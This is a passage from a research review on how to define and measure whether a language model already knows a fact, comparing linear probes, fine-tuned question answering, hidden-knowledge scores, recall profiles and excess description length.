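|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, but it appears to have done more than return the model to an earlier point in training. An edited model that recalled 34% of the product facts recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the unedited model at the stage of training when it recalled as many product facts.

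The old facts partly recovered by themselves when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping the model and training never reverses it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tried only one pretrained model.

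The same experiment also shows that plain recall can miss a fact. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 54 of the 422 old facts wrong. For 47 of these, the right answer already ranked first among the possible answers, but the model continued with something that was not an answer. In the first 25 to 30 steps of fine-tuning on new facts, recall of the old facts rose to about 93%, and all the facts that the model newly got right were among the 47.

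### Hidden knowledge in ordinary models

If a model can rank the right answer first without producing it, one could define knowledge by the ranking. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this. Take a question *q*, its correct answers *A*, a set of plausible wrong answers *B*, and a method *S* that uses the model to score each answer. They define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

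*K* = (number of pairs *a* in *A*, *b* in *B* with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|).

Under that scoring method, a model knows the answer perfectly if *K* is 1. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording per question.

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal one may use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external one. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal method was a linear probe trained on the hidden state after a question and an answer to tell right answers from wrong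 ones.

One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The published example shows two correct answers and four wrong ones, so there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of those pairs. Asking Gemma to judge each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

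On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external method. This is a relative difference, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, and the probe scored higher for every model and every type of question.

Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method. This suggests that changing the request can bring out some of what a model fails to express when producing an answer, much as in Jang and colleagues' experiment. None of the external methods involved fine-tuning on questions, so the 40% does not measure the gap between probing and fine-tuned question answering.

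The probe sometimes identified correct answers that the models never generated. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the correct answer was missing from the samples, but the probe scored it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the candidates. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1%.

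"Never" here means not in 1,000 attempts. An answer that a model gives with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being absent from 1,000 independent samples, which is about 37% if *p* is 0.1% and about 5% if *p* is 0.3%. The models may therefore have been able to produce some of these answers, but too rarely for them to show up in ordinary questioning.

Recognizing a supplied answer is also easier than producing it. A perfect ranking is stronger evidence when there are more wrong candidates, because random scores would put a single correct answer first half the time against one wrong answer, but only 1% of the time against 99.

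Another possible explanation is that the probe trained by Gekhman and colleagues partly learned to prefer clean, conventional names. Its examples of right answers were the model's first-choice answers, and its examples of wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely and sometimes odd outputs more common. The correct answers that the researchers added came from a database, so they would tend to look cleaner and more conventional than the sampled ones. Adding a wrong name from the same database, one that the model was equally unlikely to generate, would test this directly.

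### Probes on a model's own answers

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to be careful about this kind of probe. It re-examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 to tell whether a statement is true. The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. Servedio and colleagues reproduced its original success. The probe read the 16th of Llama 2-7B's 32 layers and correctly classified about 83% of true and false statements on topics it had not trained on.

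Many of the false statements in that test were easy to spot, because the researchers had made them by putting a random wrong value into a true sentence, as in the statement that zebras get around by flying. Servedio and colleagues built a harder version, in which the false statements were plausible to the model. At the same layer, a probe trained on the old statements was 74% accurate, and one trained on the new statements was 77% accurate.

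The researchers then tested the probes on the models' own answers to trivia questions. They asked each question ten times and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so guessing whether an answer was correct would give about 50% accuracy. The probes averaged only 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer, even though they had trained on the same kind of answers. A probe that separates artificial true and false statements well may therefore do little better than guessing on a model's own mistakes.

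This contradicts Gekhman and colleagues' finding less directly than it may seem to. Both studies' probes had to reject wrong answers that the models had generated, but the studies used different models and probes and measured different things. Servedio and colleagues' probe had to sort answers to many questions with a single cutoff, while *K* compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a probe scores the right and wrong answers to one question 0.3 and 0.2, and those to another 0.9 and 0.8. *K* is 1 for both questions because the right answer scores higher each time, but a cutoff of 0.5 classifies only two of the four answers correctly.

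The choice of questions also matters. Servedio and colleagues kept questions that the model answered inconsistently, because they assumed it had some knowledge of the answer but tended to make mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. A model that gives the right answer half the time may know it unreliably, or may be guessing between two plausible options. If it is guessing, its hidden states contain nothing about the right answer for a probe to find.

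Neither study can separate these possibilities, because the facts were not planted. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations that are hard to guess, but a model might still infer something about an author from the language of a book's title. The same ranking test on planted facts would avoid both problems. Researchers could compare biographies in the training text with others they had invented in the same way but left out, as Wei and colleagues did for other tests. If they drew the wrong answers at random from the same list of values as the right ones, the average *K* for the people left out should be about one half. A higher score for the people in the training text would have to come from what the model had stored about them.

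## Facts that question answering finds and linear probes miss

A linear probe can miss a fact that the model states correctly. The probe may have too few training examples, or the hidden state it reads may not contain the fact yet, because the model retrieves it only when asked or works it out while writing the answer. The hidden state might also contain the fact in a form that no weighted sum of its values can detect. A better probe would fix some of these failures, although some improvements would make the probe another kind of question answering.

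### More answers than examples

Birth dates are the simplest case. When the pretraining text contains five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuned model gives the full birth date correctly for nearly all held-out people. Their probes predict only the month, as there are 67,200 possible dates and only 50,000 people to train on. About 48% of held-out people would have a birth date that nobody in the training half shares, since (1 − 1/67,200)^50,000 is about 0.48. A probe with separate weights for each date would have no training examples of these people's dates, even if the hidden state encoded those dates clearly. It would also need 51.6 million weights, which is over 40% of the number in the model itself.

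The fine-tuned model avoids this problem because its output layer learned to produce months, days and years during pretraining. The model can therefore combine them into a date that never appeared as an answer in fine-tuning.

A probe could split the date in the same way, with one classifier each for the month, the day and the year. That would take 240 rows of weights instead of 67,200, and each year would have about 250 training examples. These classifiers would be as simple as the published ones, so their results would be just as easy to interpret. The day and year classifiers would still fail if the hidden state contained only the month. Allen-Zhu and Li report no probe for the day or the year.

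Splitting the answer doesn't help with countries and their capitals. Each capital belongs to one country, so a classifier trained on some countries never sees the right answers for the others. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, use a different linear readout that can give answers it has never seen. They take the hidden state *s* at the last token of the name and estimate the final hidden state *o*, from which the model predicts the answer:

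*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*.

The model's output layer then turns this estimate into a token, which can be any token in the vocabulary. *W* is the model's Jacobian averaged over eight examples. The Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of *o* changes when each entry of *s* changes slightly. *b* is a list of constants, and β is a number that strengthens the part of the estimate that depends on the name.

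Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the language model OLMo 3 7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. For countries' capitals, the linear map gave the same first token as the model 87.5% of the time. The true figure is probably a little lower, since they chose the map's layer and β using the same countries they tested it on.

This readout relies on the model more than an ordinary probe does, because the Jacobian summarizes what the layers between the country's name and the answer do. Those layers may therefore supply part of the answer. The 87.5% result shows that they behave almost linearly for capitals, but it does not show that the hidden state at the country's name already contained the capital.

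### Answers that the model works out as it writes

The in-text probe predicts whole university names less accurately than their first tokens, although the model writes the names almost perfectly when it completes a biography. The probe has to predict the whole name from one hidden state, while the model computes a new hidden state for every token it writes.

The universities in bioS include the University of California, Berkeley and the University of California, Irvine. Just before either name, the model only has to predict "University". It runs through all its layers again for each new token, so it may not compute the campus until it reaches the comma. Rohweder and colleagues likewise note that the last layer's hidden state is focused on the next token and may not represent later ones.

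Scoring only the first token hides this problem. For 54 of the 91 people in Rohweder and colleagues' university data, the model's next token was "University". A linear map can match the model on all 54 by predicting that token, without containing any information about which university each person attended.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in the order of answers. They fine-tuned models to give a person's company and its city together, in either order. In their slides, they report 98% accuracy with the company first and 5% with the city first. They don't name the dataset there, but their paper describes the effect for people with five reworded biographies that repeat the full name and always state the company before its city. When the facts in the biographies were also shuffled, the model answered questions about two attributes nearly perfectly.

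If a model has linked the city to the company, it has to get from the name to the company and then to the city in one pass through its layers to write the city first. If it writes the company first, it can read the company's name from its own output and only has to get from the company to the city.

The in-text probe shows the same dependence in the dataset with repeated names and a fixed order. Just before the company's name, Allen-Zhu and Li's probe predicts the first token of the company with 100% accuracy, but the first token of the city with only 72.0%. After the name, accuracy on the city rises to 99.9%. The earlier figure may be lower because the hidden state at that point identifies only the company's first token. About four of the 263 company names start with the most common first token, and those companies may be in different cities.

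Birth dates give a more extreme example. According to the slides, the fine-tuned model gives the correct full date for all held-out people, but the correct year for only 20% when asked for the year alone. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the year is partly available before the model writes anything. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model can't skip the month and day, which always came before the year in its training text.

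These results show that question answering has an advantage over probes only when the model can write the answer in an order it has learned. The advantage disappears if the model has to give a short answer immediately, as happened when Allen-Zhu and Li's model had to compare two people's majors without first writing them out.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem in GPT-4 in 2023. The model gave the right birth date for 99% of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, but when they asked whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, only 50.7% of its answers were correct. In a later version of the paper, they report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on such questions in October 2024.

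A probe could get around this by reading a later position. To test for the year, researchers could give the model the name followed by "was born on October 2," and probe the hidden state at the comma. The month and day wouldn't reveal the year, because about 300 people in bioS share each combination of month and day, and the program chose the year independently. For the company city, though, the text would have to include the company, which determines the city. The probe would then no longer test whether the model had linked the city to the person.

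The researchers also have to supply the first part of the answer, in which case they test only the rest of the fact, or let the model write it. Letting the model write it is question answering, with a probe used only for the last step.

### Facts the model retrieves only when asked

The name-only probe is also limited because its input never specifies which fact the tester wants. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe recall in three steps. Suppose the input is "Miles Davis plays the". In the early layers, the model adds information about many of Davis's attributes to the hidden state at the last token of his name. It then passes information about the relation, here playing an instrument, to the last token of the input. Finally, it retrieves the requested attribute from the hidden state at the name and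 adds it to the one at the last token of the input.

The last step usually happens through attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. Geva and colleagues found that these heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their weights. In that case, the hidden state at "Miles Davis" might do little more than identify him, and a head would supply "trumpet" when the input is about his instrument. A name-only probe would miss the fact because the model had not retrieved it yet.

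A linear probe would probably miss the fact about Davis even if the head's own calculation were linear. A head could have learned a separate link for each musician in pretraining, and a probe trained on other musicians cannot learn the link for Davis. So there can be a weighted sum that gives the right answer for every musician, even if a probe trained on half of them cannot learn it.

Models differ in which layers contribute most to recalling a fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last token of the name than the feed-forward layers do. A probing procedure that works for one model family may therefore read the wrong layer in another.

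Hernandez and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often a linear readout from the name works. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, linear maps reliably gave the model's answer for most subjects. For the rest, the model could state the facts, but a linear map could not recover most of them from the name. The relations cover linguistic and commonsense knowledge as well as facts about people and places, so 48% shouldn't be taken as the share of all facts that are linearly readable.

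The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

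The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because nearly every country has a different capital, yet Rohweder and colleagues found 87.5% agreement for capitals and only 7.5% for people's fathers. They argue that the difference depends largely on what the model has already computed about the subject before anyone asks for a particular fact. They tested this by applying a similar linear method to the prompt "X is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better the linear map specific to that relation tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

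They also let the model write freely about each subject, to see how often it would mention the answer without being asked. The table gives the results for some of the relations, in percent.

| Relation | Model mentions the answer unprompted | Answer among the readout's top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| City and its country | 96 | 71 |
| Landmark and its country | 56 | 30 |
| Person and their university | 32 | 0 |
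| Country and its capital | 29 | 42 |
| Company and its headquarters | 23 | 2 |
| Person and their father | 11 | 1 |

The two measures correlate only moderately across 14 relations, with a rank correlation of 0.57. But neither measure gives reason to expect that a name-only probe would recover someone's father, even from a model that answers correctly when asked. This may partly explain why Mehri and Schütze found that recall and linear readability often differ for real facts.

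Each person in bioS has only six attributes. If the sentences come in random order, any of the six may follow the name, so it helps the model to have all of them ready. This may be why the name-only probe works so well on the augmented datasets. A model trained on hundreds of different facts about each person might not prepare them all this way, and the probe could then do much worse than question answering. Researchers could test this by planting many more attributes per person.

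A question can also make clear which person the tester means. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their readout to the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which they attribute to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout gave words about computer-controlled machining. Names planted in a model that has also trained on web text could be confused in the same way. Adding a short description before the name would help, and the probe would remain simple as long as the description was unrelated to the attribute being predicted.

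Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. Hernandez and colleagues could recover the sport a person plays from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but accuracy fell sharply in later layers. It did not fall when they removed the words between the person's name and the sport. They suggest that the later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. Probing the middle layers is therefore an obvious way to improve the bioS probes while keeping the readout just as simple.

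The most effective change would be to include the relation in the input, for example by giving the model "Anya Briar Forger works at" and probing the last token. A linear probe should then find at least the company's first token whenever the model is about to write it. But this probe would mostly repeat cued recall and depend on wording in the same way. It would no longer show what the model computes from the name alone.

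### Information that no weighted sum can read

A hidden state can contain a fact in a form that defeats every linear probe. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and that a person works at Meta if the entries are equal and at Microsoft if they differ. The score from a linear probe is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

The average score is *b* for both the two Meta states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two Microsoft states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe therefore can't give both Meta states higher scores than both Microsoft states, whatever its weights. A nonlinear probe could multiply the two entries, which gives 1 for Meta and −1 for Microsoft.

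Saurez and colleagues' model of modular arithmetic shows that trained networks can have this problem. But that model calculated answers instead of recalling facts, and the researchers had replaced its usual linear output layer.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a controlled experiment on small transformers trained on invented facts, which were random associations between subjects and attributes. When the network was large enough and could adjust its subject embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the subjects at the input), a separate linear map for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly from those embeddings. The nonlinear feed-forward part selected the attribute requested in the input.

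The researchers then replaced all the facts with new random ones, encoded these directly in the subject embeddings and left the feed-forward part unchanged. The feed-forward part still picked out many of the right answers, so it had learned a general way to select attributes. A model can therefore need a nonlinear step to answer questions even when a linear probe can read each attribute, because a probe trained for a single attribute doesn't have to select among them.

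Hernandez and colleagues infer that GPT-J uses a nonlinear procedure to find a company's chief executive, but their evidence for nonlinear encoding is limited because they compared only linear methods, most of which used eight examples or fewer. They would have seen the same result if the hidden state for the company's name did not contain the chief executive at all and the model retrieved the answer later. To show that the encoding is nonlinear, someone would have to recover the chief executives' names from the same hidden states with a nonlinear probe.

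Hernandez and colleagues also used their linear maps in reverse, to calculate how to change a subject's hidden state so that the model would give a different answer. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the maps reproduced the model's original answers. So the model's computation can be linear enough for researchers to control its answer even where a linear readout does poorly.

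On the basic bioS dataset, small adjustments inside the network, whose layers are nonlinear, did little to raise the in-text probe's low scores. This is some indirect evidence that the hidden states did not contain the missing facts in a form slightly too complicated for a linear probe, since the adjustments might then have helped. A more direct test would train a small neural network on the same frozen hidden states and compare it with the linear probe on held-out people.

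Testing on held-out people prevents a nonlinear probe, like a linear one, from relying on answers it memorized in training. If the probe is given only frozen hidden states from the name-only input and predicts employers better than the baseline, those states must contain information about the employers.

But a probe that can use the model's other weights could take a hidden state that only identifies the person and let the remaining layers retrieve the employer. The adjustments inside the network allow this to some extent, as does a Jacobian computed from the later layers, and full fine-tuning allows it without restriction. Success would still prove that pretraining had stored the fact, but not that the fact was in the hidden state.

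A nonlinear probe's failure is also harder to interpret. Its training can get stuck in a poor solution, and with 50,000 examples it may memorize the training half instead of finding a general rule. Researchers would need to try several sizes and training settings before concluding that the hidden state lacks the fact.

### Models trained on biographies and questions together

Mixed-trained models are worth testing for planted facts that question answering finds but a name-only probe misses. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their mixed-trained model could answer most questions about held-out people even with only one biography per person, but they report probe results only for models pretrained on biographies alone.

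If a name-only probe also succeeded on the mixed-trained model, this would suggest that training on the questions ties the facts to the names, much as augmentation does. If it failed, the model would probably be retrieving each fact only when given a question about it, and the close agreement between the two tests on bioS would not extend to a model trained this way.

To find out where the retrieval happens, researchers could probe the same name in different questions. The bioS questions usually mention the attribute before the name, as in "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Researchers could use a probe to predict her employer from the hidden state at her last name, both in this question and in "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" If the probe succeeded only in the question about her company, the model would have needed more than her name to retrieve her employer.

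## What it should mean that a model already knew a fact

If a model can answer a question only after fine-tuning, it may have stored the answer in pretraining or learned it from the fine-tuning examples. In the first case, people often say that the model "already knew" the answer. That phrase could have at least six exact meanings, and a model can know the same fact under one meaning but not another. In the table, the fact is that the person named *n* has the attribute value *a*, and "the model" means the model before fine-tuning.

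| Criterion | The model already knew the fact if… |
|---|---|
| Exposure | its training text stated the fact |
| Cued recall | it continues with *a* when given the text that preceded *a* in training |
| Linear readability | a probe trained on other people's names predicts *a* from the hidden state after *n* |
| Extractability | it answers *a* when asked about *n*, after fine-tuning on questions about other people |
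| Unaided statement | with its weights unchanged, it states *a* after some prompt that doesn't give *a* away, with or without reasoning first |
| Low cost | it needs much less training to produce *a* than to produce a comparable fact that it never encountered |

A model that saw a biography once meets the exposure criterion, even if it retained nothing from it. The other five criteria require testing the model. Any one correct result could be a lucky guess, so researchers have to run these tests on facts about many people and compare the score with the baseline.

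The unaided statement criterion depends on which prompts are allowed. One possible prompt is the opening of Anya Forger's biography, which doesn't reveal her employer because the program that built bioS chose her employer independently of everything that comes before it. If such prompts are allowed, the models trained on the basic dataset know almost everyone's employer. Denying this requires limiting the prompts, for example to those that mention only the person's name and the kind of fact wanted. Much of the disagreement about what these models know is about whether to impose that limit.

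### The argument for the probe

The argument for using a linear probe to decide has three premises:

1. Probing leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.
2. The probe's training examples contain no information about the held-out people.
3. A model knows whatever a linear probe can decode from its hidden states.

The first two premises imply that whatever the probe gets right beyond the baseline was already in the model. Adding the third premise leads to the conclusion that the model already knew it.

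The first premise is only roughly true of the bioS probes, because Allen-Zhu and Li also adjusted the embedding layer. That adjustment could not have supplied the held-out answers, so for bioS it is fairly safe to conclude that the model had stored the fact.

The third premise is much more doubtful, because a model may be unable to use what a probe decodes. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues found that early in training a probe could decode information that the model's output layer did not yet express. One reply is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so a linearly readable fact is in a form that the next layer can use. But this reply does not apply to the bioS probes, because they read the last layer, and a model like GPT-2 uses that layer's hidden state only to predict the next token. If an employer were readable only there, just after the name, it could not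 help the model answer a question that continued past the name.

A weaker version of the third premise is easier to defend. It says that if a probe can decode a fact, a little training will probably enable the model to use it. Mehri and Schütze's correlation of about 0.9 between linear readability and later generalization supports this for whole relations, though less clearly for single facts. On this version, a model knows a fact if it needs only a little training to use it, and a successful probe is evidence that this is so.

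The premises also don't imply that a model lacks a fact just because a probe can't decode it. The basic bioS models complete almost every biography, although the name-only probe decodes very little.

### The argument for question answering

The argument for fine-tuned question answering is that, in ordinary usage, knowing a fact means being able to answer questions about it. On this argument, fine-tuning on questions about some people teaches the model only the format of the questions and answers, so if the model then answers correctly about held-out people, it must have known the answers already.

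Allen-Zhu and Li's view is close to the first premise. They distinguish memorizing a text from being able to extract the knowledge in it, and argue that facts a model can only recite may waste its capacity. Most users also care about whether the knowledge can be extracted.

Fine-tuning can teach the model more than the format of the answers. The examples can't contain the held-out answers, but they can teach the model, for instance, how to get from a name in a question to the stored fact. Whether the model already knew the fact then depends on how much it had to learn. If a woman learns the Spanish word for "employer" and can then answer a question in Spanish about where her sister works, she already knew the answer. It is less clear whether someone who memorized a Spanish speech by sound and later learned the language already knew the facts in it.

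A failure may not prove that the model didn't know the fact, because training is a search for suitable weights and can fail even when such weights exist. Allen-Zhu and Li's search was thorough, but it did not include training the model to recite the biography before answering.

The second objection is that the model may know the fact but not respond to the form of the request. For example, the model that Jang and colleagues trained only on statements failed on list entries. Practice with some forms also helps the model with similar new ones, but much less with forms unlike any it has practised. Fine-tuning on questions therefore reduces this problem but does not remove it.

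Success in either test shows that the model had stored something about the held-out people, but a definition of prior knowledge based on only one test will leave out some stored facts.

### Encoding and recall in 13 models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two behavioral criteria instead of one. They do not measure hidden states, partly because the weights of most commercial models are not public, and partly because they consider it an open question whether such measurements reliably show that a model has encoded a fact.

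Their facts come from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question *q*, they sample eight answers and calculate

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that the grading model cannot judge, are left out.

A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. Both supply the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, which averages 116 words. In one task the model completes the next statement, and in the other it answers a direct question at the end of the passage. A model knows a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the item that came later in the text, such as the club, and two ask for the earlier one, such as the band that first played there. Encoding is similar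 to cued recall, and knowledge is a strict form of the unaided statement criterion.

Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with and without "thinking", their term for letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out an answer it has not stored. They use the results to assign each fact one of five profiles.

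| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The remaining combination, a fact that is known without thinking but not encoded, made up less than 0.5% of cases in every model.

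In a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about 26% to 34%. With thinking, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Among the Gemma3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of these facts and 99.5% of those from popular pages. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from rarely visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular pages. Most models also did worse on reverse questions, but not when they could choose from several answers. This suggests that the models stored the association in a form that made the answer easier to recognize than to produce.

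In the models designed for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. The questions ask for single facts, so there is little to deduce. Thinking also made repeated answers more consistent, and they would have become less consistent if the gain had come from trying more varied answers.

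This is good evidence that a wrong answer often doesn't mean the fact is missing, but the definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four of the others. If all six tasks were equally hard and the model passed each independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know about 66% (0.9⁴). Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but some of the reported gap must come from the difference in definitions.

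The passage might also help a strong model guess the answer. The researchers selected facts that were hard to guess, and the small Gemma model's 85% failure rate suggests that the passages don't make the answers obvious. Testing the models on passages about events after their training would show more directly how often a strong model can guess the answer.

Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. They compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions of the same questions, but did not try list entries or other forms that a model might have had little practice with. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict that of Jang and colleagues.

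By these criteria, the employers in the basic bioS dataset are encoded but not known. But the reverse questions would need to change, because about 380 invented people share each employer, so "Who works at Meta Platforms?" has no single right answer.

### The cost of bringing a fact out

A different approach is to ask how much the model has to learn from fine-tuning before it can answer. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length, or EDL. Let *ℓᵢ* be the model's loss on the *i*th training answer, in bits, just before it trains on that answer. Let *L* be its average loss on new test questions once training has finished. For *n* training answers,

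EDL = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓₙ*) − *nL*.

The sum is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the same starting model and trains it in the same way as the answers arrive. Subtracting *nL* removes the bits it would still take to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. The difference measures how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it predict new ones.

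Suppose we fine-tune three models on questions about four people's employers. A model that guesses among 263 equally likely employers has a loss of about 8 bits per answer. The losses below are invented for illustration.

| Starting model | Losses on the four answers | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has stored the employers and quickly learns to state them | 8, 3, 1, 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
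| Has no accessible employers, but expects one of the 263 names | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Has no accessible employers, and must learn what the answers look like | 14, 9, 8, 8 | 39 | 8 | 7 |

In the middle row, the EDL is zero because one person's employer provides no information about another's. Donoway and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random labels: if the training answers don't help predict the test answers, the expected EDL is zero for a model that already gives every label an equal chance. Allen-Zhu and Li's fully fine-tuned models memorized answers about 50,000 people, or about 2.3 million bits. None of those bits would count towards EDL, because they don't help predict answers about anyone else. If memorization made the models confidently wrong about held-out people, EDL could be negative.

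Donoway and colleagues use the change in EDL per example as the training set grows to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Elicitation is training that brings out an existing capability, while teaching creates a new one. In elicitation, EDL per example should fall from the start, because a few examples are enough to show the model what to do. In the top row of the table, if the test loss at each stage equals the loss on the next answer, EDL per example is 5 bits after one answer, then 4.5, 4 and 3. Total EDL should also be small relative to the improvement that training produces.

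In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first. Suppose the pretraining text had left out every sentence about company cities. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the model where each of the 263 companies is based. In one of their simplified models, a task has *K* separate items, one example is enough to learn an item, and learning it reduces the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then

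(*K*Δ/*n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) *e*^(−*n*/*K*)].

EDL rises until *n* is about 1.79*K* and then falls. For 263 companies, the peak would come at about 470 questions, when roughly 83% of the companies would have appeared. A researcher who measured EDL only with large training sets would therefore miss the rise.

Learning the format can look like elicitation. In the bottom row of the table, EDL per example falls from 5 bits to 3.5, 2.3 and 1.8, although the model can't access anyone's employer. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the format beforehand. With planted facts, the final test loss is another check, because it can fall below 8 bits only if the model has stored something about the held-out people.

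They also summarize experiments from a companion paper on arithmetic and reasoning in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models that were first taught a related skill needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information for the main task. When researchers trained only a small set of added weights, performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation and at more than 1 bit in teaching. These results are encouraging, but they concern skills, and stored facts may not show the same pattern.

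EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so comparisons are only meaningful if those stay the same. Because EDL measures learning across a whole set of questions, it can help show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability to answer questions about people's employers, but not whether the model already knew where Anya Forger works.

### When an answer is within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can produce in practice. They call the responses a model can reach with limited sampling, searching and training its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes those responses more likely, and creates one if it brings new responses within reach. The paper sets out a position and reports no experiments.

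Its argument uses an analogy with free energy in physics. Let *p*₀(*y*|*x*) be the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*. Training gives each response an energy *E*, which is lower for responses that the examples or rewards favor. If training also penalizes departures from the original model, with strength β, the best new distribution is

*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(−*E*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

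where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies the old probabilities by a factor, so a response that starts out rare needs a large advantage in energy to become common. If the model gives the right employer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 50%, the right answer overtakes the wrong one only when its energy is lower by more than β ln 50, or about 3.9β.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. The model may already give the response reliably, in which case training only stabilizes it. The response may be rare but appear in a large sample. It may lie behind a barrier, so that the model must take several unlikely steps to reach it. Or it may be out of reach without new information. The employers in the basic bioS dataset resemble the case with a barrier, because the model could reach them by reciting the biography but is unlikely to do so when asked a question.

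The account is useful because it doesn't assume that a particular training method always elicits knowledge or always creates it. As a definition of knowing a fact, though, it doesn't rule out guessing. A model that picked one of the 263 employers at random would name the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts for about 98% of people. By this definition, it would know those people's employers despite having stored nothing about anybody, so the test has to compare the model's success rate with that of guessing. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why training on some people should help the model answer questions about others.

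### Latent traces and learning speed

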